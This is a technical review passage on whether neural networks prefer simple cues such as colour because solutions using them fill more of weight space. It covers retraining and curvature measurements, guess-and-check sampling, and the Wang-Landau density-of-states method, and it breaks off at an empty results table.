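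The result may also depend on the settings for retraining. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on photographs in which the position of a small box revealed the class, then continued training on 2,500 photographs without boxes. In one comparison, 90% of the original images had a box. They tested the networks by keeping the box but replacing the photograph with a random one, so a network that ignored the box would score about 10%. The networks scored 90.7% after retraining with small steps and 46.6% after retraining with medium steps. Whether a network keeps its cue thus depends on the step size, which doesn't affect how many solutions use the cue.

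### Following a curve between two solutions

Scimeca and colleagues also traced a curve between solutions that used different cues, along which the loss on the diagonal dataset stays near zero. They looked for the point where the network changes from one cue to the other, reasoning that if colour solutions fill most of the solution set, most of the curve should lie among them.

The curves have the form

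$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta_{12} + t^2\theta_2$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two solutions and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The authors adjust the third point, $\theta_{12}$, until the loss is low along the whole curve. On the curve from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network used colour until it was close to the orientation end. Between ethnicity and gender, the ethnicity part was longer. The change was usually quick and happened only once.

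This measurement depends less on where training goes, but it is a poor measure of volume. A curve has one dimension, while the solution set extends in hundreds of thousands. If one tube in a 1,000-dimensional space is nine times as long as another, but the shorter tube is 1% wider, the shorter tube has about 2,300 times the volume. Researchers can measure the volume around a trained network more directly, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports volumes that span many orders of magnitude, too wide a range to infer from a ratio of lengths along a curve.

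Many other curves would have connected the same solutions. Lubana and colleagues found curves of the same form between networks that used a box and networks that didn't, and they note that the curve depends on the data used to find it. A straight line between such networks crossed a region of high loss, even after the researchers reordered one network's units to match the other's. They also show that, in a large enough network, some low-loss path connects any two solutions, however differently they work. Finding a path is therefore no evidence that either kind of solution is common. The length of each part would estimate abundance only if the path visited solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, and the search for $\theta_{12}$ doesn't ensure that.

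### Measuring curvature

If the loss surface around a solution is flat, the weights can change a little without spoiling the fit, which suggests a larger low-loss region. In initial plots of the loss along two random directions in weight space, the surface looked wide and flat around colour solutions, and narrow and steep around orientation solutions. The difference was smaller on the faces, where the surface looked slightly flatter around ethnicity solutions than around age solutions.

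They then estimated the average curvature by taking 100 random steps of the same length $\epsilon$ from the solution and calculating

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\text{average loss after a step} - \text{loss at the solution}}{\epsilon^2}$$

Any constant slope cancels out because steps in opposite directions are equally likely. For small steps, the remainder is proportional to the average curvature over all the weights. Orientation again had the steepest surface on the coloured shapes. On the faces, however, gender had the steepest surface, and it comes second in the preference order. If flatness tracked preference, age should have been the steepest.

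Average curvature is not a reliable guide to volume, even close to the solution. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 1 in each of two directions, and another has curvatures of 1.99 and 0.01. The averages are equal, but the region below any given loss is about seven times larger around the second minimum, because it is so wide in the flat direction.

Curvature also depends on which weights the network uses to represent a function. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) cites a result by Dinh and colleagues that rescaling the weights can change flatness by any amount without changing the network's output. For example, a network might multiply its input by two weights, both equal to 1. Doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output the same, but with a squared-error loss it more than doubles the average curvature at a perfect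 fit. Such rescaling changes distances too, so it affects the retraining and curve measurements.

### How complex each cue is

Scimeca and colleagues explain the abundance they infer by the complexity of the cues. Following earlier work on the complexity of learning tasks, they define a cue's complexity as the length of the shortest description of any function that predicts the labels well enough:

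$$K(p_{Y|X}) = \min_{\mathcal{L}(f;X,Y)<\delta} K(f)$$

Here $p_{Y|X}$ is the rule that assigns labels $Y$ to images $X$, $K(f)$ is the description length of a function $f$, and $\delta$ is the largest loss allowed. No algorithm can compute $K(f)$ in general, so the researchers used the number of weights in a network instead. For each cue, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn the labels with less than 1% training error.

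Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. Networks preferred the cues in the same order. The abundance of solutions that use simple cues was inferred, without being measured, from the theory that functions with short descriptions tend to fill more of weight space.

The estimates are also coarse. They rise nearly fourfold from colour to scale and again from scale to shape, about as much as doubling the number of channels in each layer would produce. If the authors tried only widths that doubled each time, each estimate could be almost four times too high.

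More importantly, these numbers come from training networks. A network passes the test only if gradient descent finds weights that fit, so it can fail even when such weights exist. A cue that is hard to learn will therefore seem complex. Networks may also avoid a cue because it is hard to learn, so this kind of complexity could match their preferences even if abundance played no part.

A more recent approach measures complexity in bits. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest message that describes both a model and the labels it fails to predict. Up to a constant, the expected length is

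$$\text{bits for the model} + N \times \text{excess bits per label}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. With few examples, a simple but less accurate cue gives the shorter message. If a better cue costs 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, it becomes worthwhile at 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues report that the cues used by trained networks changed with the amount of data in the way this theory predicts.

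When the cues predict the labels equally well, as in the diagonal dataset, the second term is the same for all of them. The theory then predicts that the network will prefer the simplest cue, whatever the amount of data. One could test this by repeating the experiment with diagonal datasets of different sizes. But the measure of complexity still depends on training. Marty and colleagues estimate the number of bits needed to describe a model with prequential coding, in which a learner predicts each new label after training on the earlier ones, and they note that the result depends on the learner.

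### How closely the orders agree

The orders from the different measurements are easiest to compare side by side.

| Measurement | Coloured shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (ResNet20) | colour, scale, shape, orientation | ethnicity, gender, age |
| Distance before retraining changes the cue, longest first | colour, shape, scale, orientation | ethnicity, gender, age |
| Part of a low-loss curve, longer first | colour, orientation | ethnicity, gender |
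| Curvature | orientation steepest | gender steepest |
| Weights needed to learn the cue, fewest first | colour, scale, shape, orientation | not measured |

For the coloured shapes, the preference order and the retraining order differ by one swap. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of cues and $d$ is the difference between a cue's two ranks. Scale and shape each differ by one rank, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$.

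Agreement this high could be due to chance, because four cues have only 24 possible orders. One matches the preference order exactly, and three others differ from it by one swap of neighbouring cues. A random order would therefore agree at least this well 4 times in 24, or about 17% of the time. Colour was also almost bound to come first in the retraining experiment. With colour fixed in first place, 3 of the 6 possible orders of the remaining cues agree at least this well.

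The face dataset adds a little evidence, since the rankings of three cues would match exactly by chance one time in six. If we treat the two datasets as independent, the chance of agreement at least this good on both is 1 in 36. The complexity estimates match all four ranks, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. So chance alone is not a very convincing explanation for the whole pattern. But these calculations don't show whether the measurements agree because abundance causes preference or because both depend on how easily networks learn each cue.

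### Other explanations for the same order

Wolnitza and Dellen attribute their result to learning speed. When they trained networks on one cue at a time, the dots took about 95 epochs to learn and the symbols about 849. They suggest that both cues lead to equally good minima and that training settles in the one it can reach sooner. If so, the symbol solutions could be as abundant as the dot solutions, or even more abundant.

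Another candidate is how easily a linear classifier can read a cue from the network's internal activity before training, when the weights are still random. Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), found that when two features predicted the labels equally well, networks favoured the one that was easier to read in this way. This measure requires training only the linear classifier, so it doesn't depend on where training of the full network ends.

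The images themselves may also lead a network to prefer one cue. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks first learn the features that account for most of the variance in the raw data. In a set of red and green handwritten digits, the difference between the average red image and the average green image accounts for 25.43% of the variance. This share is the sum of the two colour averages' squared distances from the overall average, weighted by group size, divided by the total squared distance of all images from the overall average. Colour predicted the label correctly for only 90% of those digits, so the experiment doesn't test equally valid cues. However, one could calculate the share for each cue in a diagonal dataset without training a network.

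Colour probably does well on all these measures, so networks' preference for it doesn't show which explanation is right. Distinguishing the explanations requires pairs of cues for which they predict different preferences, such as a pair where one cue is quicker to learn but has fewer solutions than the other. Scale and shape might be such a pair, if a better measure of volume confirmed that shape solutions are more abundant.

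Nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the measurements of the solution space, and the 2023 study by Scimeca and colleagues measured only preference. Later papers still repeat the claim. For example, *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states in its review of earlier work that networks prefer features with low complexity because these features dominate the parameter space.

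### A procedure for measuring preference

The diagonal dataset is still the best starting point for a new test. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Choose cues that can vary independently, and use at least three labels. With two cues and two labels, every answer to a conflict example matches one cue or the other, so a network that uses something else goes unnoticed. With more than two cues, use at least as many labels as cues, so that some images set all the cues against one another.

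2. Give every cue the same number of classes and every class the same number of images, and vary everything else at random. Then train the network on the whole table once for each cue, labelled by that cue alone, to check that it can learn them all. Orientation would have failed this check. Equal classes don't make cues equally strong, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* notes that networks sometimes rely on a feature that predicts the label less well than another, so the experimenter should record each cue's strength too.

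3. Keep every combination off the diagonal out of training, and use these images only as conflict examples. Set aside some new diagonal images as well, to measure ordinary accuracy.

4. Fix the loss at which training stops, and run the network from many random starts. If every run ends with the same cue, 59 runs put the 95% lower limit on the preference at 95%, and 299 runs put it at 99%. It is worth testing each network at several points during training, since a network can change its cue after it first fits the data.

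5. For each run, report the share of conflict examples on which the answer matches each cue and the share on which it matches none, and state the cut-off for saying that a network uses a cue. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) gives figures of this kind for images with four shapes and four textures. One convolutional network answered by shape on 5.6% of conflict examples and by texture on 87.9%, which leaves 6.5% that match neither. The network also mislabelled 10.6% of the images on which shape and texture agreed, so the unexplained answers may be ordinary mistakes and not signs of a third cue. Runs that fall below the cut-off for every cue should stay in the total as mixed or unexplained solutions, because leaving them out would inflate the preference for the others.

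## Counting solutions by drawing weights at random

We can estimate abundance directly from its definition. We repeatedly draw a full set of weights from the reference distribution and run the network on the training examples. We discard any network that gets one wrong, run the rest on the conflict examples, and record which cue each follows. Once enough networks have passed, the share of them that follow colour is an estimate of colour's abundance.

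This method is guess and check, the procedure behind the volume hypothesis, followed by a count of the solutions that use each cue. It involves no training, so the result can't simply reflect where training tends to go, as the retraining distances of Scimeca and colleagues may have. The draws are independent, so the margin of error is easy to calculate. But the method needs so many draws that it is practical only for very small training sets.

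### A network with one unit

Suppose a network is a single unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c > 0$ and 0 otherwise. In the reference distribution, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post about research on the parameter-function map, calculated how often such a unit computes three simple functions. On average, it outputs 1 for every input in 13 of 48 draws, computes "or" in 2 and computes "and" in 1. Similar integrals give the probabilities of the remaining functions.

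We can treat the two inputs as cues and train a network on two examples in which they agree. The input (0, 0) has label 0 and (1, 1) has label 1. Four rules fit these examples, and they differ only in how they label (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the cues conflict.

| Rule | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) | Probability per draw | Share of solutions | Share if cue 1 is three times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
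| Follow cue 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/48 | 28.6% | 63.3% |
| Follow cue 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/48 | 28.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 if either cue is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/48 | 28.6% | 26.7% |
| 1 only if both cues are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/48 | 14.3% | 3.3% |

With equal strengths, each cue has an abundance of 2/7, and the other 3/7 of the solutions mix the two. If $x_1$ takes the values 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 1, cue 1's abundance rises to 63%, although the labels and the distribution of the weights haven't changed. 30% of the solutions still mix the cues. An experimenter who tested only (1, 0) would count the "either" rule as following cue 1 and report an abundance of 90% instead of 63%.

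### How many draws it takes

If a share $\hat{A}_k$ of $N$ accepted networks uses cue $k$, the usual 95% interval for its abundance is approximately

$$\hat{A}_k \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{A}_k(1-\hat{A}_k)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 accepted networks, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many networks. The formula for this margin is inaccurate for very rare cues. If none of 1,000 accepted networks follows shape, the 95% upper limit on shape's abundance is about 0.3%, which is 3 divided by the number of accepted networks.

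A thousand networks is a modest number. The expense lies in finding them, because the average number of draws per accepted network is one divided by the probability that a random network fits. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, estimated this probability by dividing the number of accepted networks by the total number of draws. They compared it with what a completely random labelling would achieve. With two labels and $n$ training examples, a random labelling is right on all of them with probability

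$$\frac{1}{2^n}$$

At that rate, 16 examples require 65,536 draws per solution, and 32 examples require about 4.3 billion. A computer that tested 10,000 networks a second would collect 1,000 solutions for 16 examples in under two hours, but would need almost 14 years for 32 examples. More labels increase the number of draws. With three, as in the experiment with coloured shapes, 16 examples require about 43 million draws per solution. Stopping at a network's first mistake saves time, since with two labels a program then checks only about two examples per draw, but it doesn't reduce the number of draws.

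Real images are usually easier to fit than this baseline implies. Peleg and Hein also ran the procedure on 128 images of the digits 0 and 7, which would have taken about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ draws per solution at the baseline rate. They could finish because a network's answers to different images are not independent. The probability of fitting all the examples is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{fit}) = \Pr(\text{1st right}) \times \Pr(\text{2nd right} \mid \text{1st right}) \times \cdots$$

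For a random labelling, every factor is one half. But a network with random weights tends to give similar images the same answer, so once it has labelled several zeros correctly, it will probably label the next one correctly too. If every factor were 0.9, finding one solution for 128 images would take about 720,000 draws on average.

This advantage depends on the labels. Every draw produces one of the $2^n$ possible labellings, so the labellings' probabilities add up to one and average $1/2^n$. If labellings that group similar images together are more likely than average, others must be less likely. The chance of fitting a very small training set can also fall below the $1/2^n$ baseline, because random networks often give every input the same answer, as Peleg and Hein point out. The single unit gives every input the same answer in 26 of 48 draws. With equal cues, it therefore fits its two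 training examples 14.6% of the time, while a random labelling would fit them 25% of the time.

Adding diagonal images, on which all the cues agree, raises the cost but doesn't disturb the comparison between cues. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that a larger dataset changes the loss landscape and thus which minima are large. A network that labels every image by colour fits any diagonal dataset, however large, and so does a network that labels every image by shape. New diagonal images remove only networks that had fitted the earlier ones in some other way. If $\mu_{\text{colour}}$ and $\mu_{\text{shape}}$ are the probabilities of drawing the two kinds of network, then

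$$\frac{A_{\text{colour}}}{A_{\text{shape}}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{colour}}}{\mu_{\text{shape}}}$$

for any number of training images. Both abundances rise as the training set grows, while their ratio stays the same. A small training set could therefore reveal the ratio in principle. In practice, most networks that fit a handful of images may follow neither cue closely enough to count. A looser cut-off for "uses colour" would admit more of them, but the ratio would then no longer be exactly constant, because some of those networks would fail on new diagonal images.

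### Why simple functions can be common

Whether many solutions use colour depends on how often random weights produce each function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reported clear evidence of simplicity bias in a model network for Boolean functions, which turn a set of yes/no inputs into a yes/no output. It also reported this bias in larger networks applied to CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

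Boolean functions suit this kind of experiment because you can write a whole function down. Four yes/no inputs have 16 possible combinations, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, functions. Seven inputs give 128 combinations and $2^{128}$ functions. If a network with seven inputs computed all of these functions equally often, a billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice, so any function that keeps coming up must be far more common than average. A function that never appears in a billion draws might have a probability of one in a trillion or zero, so sampling can test the bias among common functions but reveals little about rare ones.

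The upper bound on a function's probability comes from an argument about codes. Suppose that someone knows the network's design and the reference distribution. They could in principle work out the probability $p(f)$ of every function $f$ and assign short codewords to the common ones, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. A good code needs about $\log_2(1/p(f))$ bits for $f$, so a function that turns up once in 1,024 draws gets a codeword of about 10 bits. Together with a program that describes the network and the code, the codeword specifies the function completely. If that program takes $c$ bits, the shortest description of $f$, with length $K(f)$, satisfies

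$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{p(f)} + c$$

up to a small rounding term. Rearranging gives

$$p(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$$

A high-probability function must therefore have a short description. The program needs only the network's design, not a particular set of weights, so $c$ can be small even when the network is large.

Because this is only an upper bound, a simple function can still have probability zero. For example, the rule "answer 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1" is short, but the single unit can't compute it with any weights. We also can't use the bounds to determine which of two cues is more probable. If colour's description is 10 bits shorter than shape's, colour's upper bound is 1,024 times higher, but its probability could still be lower. When $c$ is larger than $K(f)$, the bound is above one and excludes nothing. This is most likely for the simplest functions, which are the ones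 of interest here.

Even if colour were by far the most common single rule, most solutions might not use it. In the example with three colours and three shapes, 729 rules fit the training data. If a random network is 100 times as likely to compute the colour rule as any one of the others, colour's abundance is still only $100/(100 + 728)$, or about 12%, because there are so many other rules. *A brief note on simplicity bias* makes the related point that it is unclear which precise statement best captures the phrase "biased towards simplicity". For cues, it matters whether the phrase means that complicated rules are rare individually or as a group.

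Researchers have to replace $K(f)$ with a proxy, which is why the version of the bound that Scimeca and colleagues quote contains an estimated description length and two constants, $a$ and $b$. One simple proxy is the length of a function's answers, listed in a fixed order, after a compression program has shortened them. This misses some regularities. For example, a compression program would not shorten the binary digits of pi, even though a short program can print them.

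One commenter on the forum post objected to describing the results in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the technical name for $K(f)$, because the proxies detect only some ways of compressing a function. Chris Mingard, whose research the post explains, agreed that it wasn't the best measure here. He added that the relationship between probability and complexity seemed to hold quite accurately for several measures. For a cue such as colour, the experimenter would also have to choose how to list a network's answers to images, and that choice could affect the measured complexity.

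The strength of the bias also varies with the network. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed it by moving networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow as they pass through the layers. According to Pakman and colleagues, moving networks towards the chaotic regime weakened the bias and made them generalise worse. So the claim that simple cues have abundant solutions should come with a description of the network and how its weights were drawn.

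### From the number of guesses to the number of errors

If random weights favour simple functions, guess and check should sometimes generalise well. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, rejects the assumption that all models are equally likely before training and suggests that the distribution favours simple functions from the outset. Berchenko and, separately, Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) link the average number of guesses to the number of training examples needed, as Pakman and colleagues explain.

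Let $p$ be the probability that one random draw computes the target function, the one that produced the labels. If the procedure ignored the data and waited for the target, it would take $1/p$ guesses on average. It stops earlier if another function happens to fit. The danger is that this function makes many errors on new data. A function with an error rate above $\epsilon$ labels $n$ independent training examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Since fewer than $1/p$ such functions come up on average before the target does, the probability of accepting one of them is at most

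$$\frac{1}{p}\,e^{-\epsilon n}$$

The same formula would hold if the procedure chose from a fixed list of $1/p$ functions, so Pakman and colleagues call $1/p$ the size of an effective hypothesis class. If one draw in a million computes the target, about 340 examples are enough to keep the error rate below 5% with 95% probability. If only one draw in a billion does, about 140 more are needed. The number of weights doesn't enter the formula, so a network with far more weights than examples can still generalise well if a large enough share of draws compute the target.

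When all the cues predict the label, this argument gives no reason to expect one over another. Colour and shape are both target functions, because neither makes any errors on new diagonal images. The bound only limits errors on images like those in the training set, and conflict examples are deliberately different. The choice between the cues depends on the ratio of their values of $p$, which are inputs to the argument.

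### Does guess and check generalise like training?

Chiang and colleagues tried guess and check on real images. They drew each weight of a small convolutional network, a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, uniformly between −1 and 1. The tasks had two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training examples. By their account, such a network can label every training example correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. In a smaller demonstration, they used a "poisoned" loss to train networks that fitted 11 examples but failed on five test examples. The solutions found by random draws still had about the same test accuracy as those found by gradient descent, even though the draws could have landed on bad solutions like these.

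However, Chiang and colleagues compared test accuracy only within bins of networks with similar losses. They normalised the weights before calculating the loss, because multiplying all the weights in this kind of network by a large number lowers the loss of any network that already labels the training set correctly, without changing its answers. According to the slides, gradient descent would do much better without the bins, because most networks found by guessing have higher losses.

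Whether to use the bins depends on the question. Comparing within a bin tests whether gradient descent and random guessing find different solutions when both fit equally well. The overall averages show whether a trained network resembles a typical solution. When abundance and preference use the same loss threshold, a comparison between them must include the solutions that training rarely finds.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and objected to two parts of it. One was the starting weights for gradient descent. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for a network of this kind, so its outputs are large too. Once such a network fits the training set, its loss and gradients are already small, so training nearly stops. The same problem arose in the two-weight example, where runs that stopped at the first fit gave a different result from longer ones.

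To measure the effect, they used each method to produce 2,000 networks from the same 16 images (eight zeros and eight sevens), then tested the networks on 2,008 other images. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With better starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

The overall size of the weights in a layer doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number scales the final outputs without changing the predicted label. Changing only the spread of each layer in the reference distribution therefore can't change any cue's abundance among all the networks that fit. The two-weight example was different because it changed one weight's spread relative to that of another weight in the same layer.

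Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from 500 networks found by guess and check. These networks already made no training errors, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. Because the starting networks were a random sample of solutions, the change must come from training, which moved them to a part of the solution set that random draws seldom reach. This is strong evidence against the view that gradient descent picks solutions in proportion to their volume, at least with 16 training images. The networks were never given conflict examples, so it remains unknown whether the cue would change along with the accuracy.

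The other objection is that the adjusted loss can be misleading when comparing networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This norm can be a poor measure of how strongly a layer amplifies its input. A layer of 100 units that passes its input on unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10. For three such layers, the divisor is 1,000. With 400 units in each layer, it becomes 8,000, although the network still computes the same thing.

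Peleg and Hein divided the network's output by an estimate of how fast it can change with the input, using the largest rate of change over all the training and test images. The result is related to the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network changes its answer. Wider networks found by guessing appeared to generalise better at a given loss with the original adjustment, but worse with the new one. To avoid relying on either adjustment, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy.

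### Width and depth

They then varied the network's width, the number of units or filters in each layer. The versions of LeNet for MNIST ranged from 269 weights to 43,746. For each training set size, they used each method to produce 100 networks that fitted the data, and averaged the results over four sets of training images. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, but the accuracy of randomly drawn solutions stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrower networks on CIFAR10. The probability that a random network fits the training set didn't change much either, so the benefit of width came from training. If cues behave in the same way, a wider network could show a stronger preference for colour even if colour were no more abundant among the solutions.

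Depth had a different effect: as Peleg and Hein went from two layers to five, guess and check generalised worse, and networks that fitted became harder to find. Gradient descent also did worse, except on easy tasks such as telling 0 from 7, where it stayed about the same. Since trained and random networks followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attributed the decline to the network's design. They suspect that guess and check would also benefit from depth with enough data, and don't claim that depth is harmful in general. They found similar patterns for width and depth in a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

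The pattern is partly different in matrix factorisation. The model is a product of two or more matrices, with some entries of the product used as training data and the others as test data. Under guess and check, generalisation provably worsens as the matrices get wider and improves as their number grows.

A table with two rows and two columns illustrates the effect of width. Suppose the true top row is 1 and 2, the true bottom row is 3 and 6, and the training data include every entry except the 6. If the inner dimension of the product is one, the rows must be multiples of each other, so a random solution that matches the first three entries must have $2 \times 3 / 1 = 6$ as the fourth. With Gaussian weights on a suitable scale, the four entries become almost independent as the inner dimension grows, so the fourth entry of a random solution that matches the other three is close to random.

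Adding more matrices has the opposite effect. In a long product of random matrices of fixed size, one direction usually grows much faster than the others, so the rows become nearly multiples of one another and the missing entry is again close to 6. This helps only because the rows of the true table are multiples of one another. If the true fourth entry were 10, a deep product would favour the wrong answer even more strongly than a wide one.

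The different results for depth are therefore compatible. Adding layers changes which functions are common, and this improves generalisation only when the common functions suit the task. Adding layers could likewise make solutions that use colour more or less common, and we can't yet predict which from theory alone.

The evidence from guess and check also comes almost entirely from tiny training sets. Chiang and colleagues used another gradient-free method, pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. According to the slides, accuracy was similar with more examples and more classes, but these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Pattern search improves on the solution it already has, so its outcome depends on basins of attraction as well as on volume. Pakman and colleagues used histogram methods, which can estimate volume for larger datasets, and found that gradient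 descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows.

### Adding the tally by cue

Chiang and colleagues scored their accepted networks by test accuracy, as did Peleg and Hein, so neither set of results shows the abundance of any cue. Chiang comes close on one slide, stating that one of two decision boundaries has more than 10,000 times the volume of the other. Chiang suggests that such differences might explain why small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier.

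Measuring abundance would require few changes to the existing experiments. Peleg and Hein's task could use red zeros and green sevens for training, with green zeros and red sevens as conflict examples. Adding a third digit and a third colour would help identify networks that follow neither cue. At the baseline rate, nine training images with three labels would take 19,683 draws per solution on average, or about 20 million draws for 1,000 solutions.

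Many of the sampled networks will probably use neither cue consistently. With 16 ordinary training images, Peleg and Hein's random solutions misclassified about 17% of test images, even though the cues did not conflict. Repeating the tally with 6, 9 and 12 training images would help. As the training set grows, the share of networks that use neither cue consistently should fall, while the ratio of consistent colour networks to consistent shape networks should stay roughly the same.

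If the ratio is close to the 10,000 to 1 on Chiang's slide, 1,000 accepted networks would probably include none that use the rarer cue. The experiment would then show which cue has more solutions but give only a lower limit on the ratio. One could learn more by labeling the whole table of combinations by the rarer cue and estimating how often a random network fits those labels. But a network would then have to get many more images right, so simple guessing would be even slower.

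## Estimating abundance when random draws never fit the data

Drawing random networks until one fits the training set becomes infeasible long before the set reaches a useful size. Even if a network that fit all the earlier images had a 90% chance of getting the next one right, finding one that fits 600 images would take about $3 \times 10^{27}$ draws on average.

Physicists face the same problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy, because common arrangements can outnumber rare ones by factors as large as these. They call this count, as a function of energy, the *density of states*. For a network, the density $g(T)$ is the volume of weight settings that label $T$ training images correctly. A joint density $g(T, Q)$ divides that volume further, for example by test accuracy $Q$. With a joint density over training accuracy and the cue in use, we could calculate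 abundance by division.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Fugao Wang and David Landau published a way to estimate such densities in 2001, in *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*. Their algorithm changes a few weights at a time instead of drawing each network afresh, and it makes a level of accuracy harder to enter the more often it has visited that level. The size of each level's final penalty gives the estimate of $g$.

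To see why, suppose there are 1,000 weight settings, of which one fits the data and 999 don't. An ordinary random walk spends 0.1% of its time at the one that fits. Now suppose each setting's sampling weight is divided by a penalty $g$, the number of settings at its level. The 999 failures then have a total sampling weight of $999 \times 1/999 = 1$, the same as the single solution, so the walk spends half its time at each level. Conversely, any penalties that make the walk spend equal time at every level must be proportional to $g$.

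The algorithm finds the penalties as it goes:

1. Set $g = 1$ at every level and start an empty histogram $H$, which counts visits. Set the update factor $f$ to $e$, about 2.718, so that $\log f = 1$.

2. Flip or change a few weights at random and calculate the level of the new network.

3. Accept the change with probability $\min(1, g/g')$, where $g$ is the current estimate at the old level and $g'$ the estimate at the new one.

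4. Add 1 to $H$ and $\log f$ to $\log g$ at the level where the walk now stands, even if it rejected the change.

5. When the histogram is nearly flat, for example when every level has more than 80% of the average number of visits, replace $f$ with its square root. This halves $\log f$. Empty the histogram, keep $g$, and continue.

Suppose the training set has 30 images and the current network labels 29 correctly. The estimates so far are $\log g(29) = 3$ and $\log g(30) = 1$. A proposed change gets all 30 right. The ratio $g/g'$ is $e^{3-1}$, or about 7.4, so the walk accepts the change, and $\log g(30)$ rises to 2. The next proposal leads back to 29, and the walk accepts it with probability $e^{2-3}$, or about 37%. If the walk rejects it, $\log g(30)$ rises to 3, and the next proposal to return to 29 is certain to be accepted. The walk therefore moves readily to perfect fits while their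 estimated abundance is low, but staying there raises the estimate and makes the walk more likely to leave.

Steps of this size leave the estimate rough. According to Wang and Landau, the error remaining once the histogram is flat is proportional to $\log f$, which is why the method shrinks $\log f$. After 17 halvings, each visit changes $\log g$ by only about 0.0000076.

A single walk can take very long to cover a wide range. In the *replica exchange* version, several walkers each cover one window of the range, and neighbouring windows overlap. Two walkers whose networks both lie in the overlap occasionally propose to swap them. If walker 1 holds network $x$ and walker 2 holds network $y$, they swap with probability

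$$\min\left(1, \frac{g_1(x)\,g_2(y)}{g_1(y)\,g_2(x)}\right)$$

where $g_1(x)$ is walker 1's estimate at the level of $x$. With logarithms of 5 and 4 on the top and 6 and 4 on the bottom, for example, the probability is $e^{-1}$, again about 37%. Swaps help because two networks in the same window may be connected only through networks outside it. Each walker's $\log g$ has an arbitrary starting height, so at the end the experimenter shifts the curves up or down until they agree as closely as possible in the overlaps.

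### Binary networks with up to 600 training images

In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) applied the algorithm to small networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings. A network with 100 such weights has $2^{100}$ settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than $10^{13}$ years.

Mele and colleagues measured only training error, so their densities can't distinguish solutions that use different cues. But their results do show how much the number of solutions depends on the data. In one experiment, the two classes were clouds of random points on opposite sides of the origin. When the clouds were close together, most settings labelled about half the points correctly. As the clouds moved apart, the density's peak split in two, and most settings labelled nearly every point correctly or nearly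 every point wrongly. A cue that separates the classes more strongly may therefore have more solutions, as in the two-weight example, although Mele and colleagues didn't test competing cues.

Pakman and colleagues added test accuracy, using three convolutional networks with binary weights. The base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units as the base network and 151,862 weights. The images came from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in the same format. Training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among ten classes.

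Each proposal flipped between three and nine weights, with the number chosen so that the walk accepted about 40% of proposals. Four or six walkers ran in parallel, each on its own graphics processor. To reduce computation, the walks rejected any proposed network with more than five training errors or with test accuracy outside a band 10 percentage points wide around the peak of the density.

The density of perfect fits falls so quickly on either side of its peak that a randomly chosen perfect fit would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by BinaryConnect, a gradient method that stores a continuous number for each weight but uses only its sign in the network. They trained once with the whole training set at every step (full-batch) and once with small batches.

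| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
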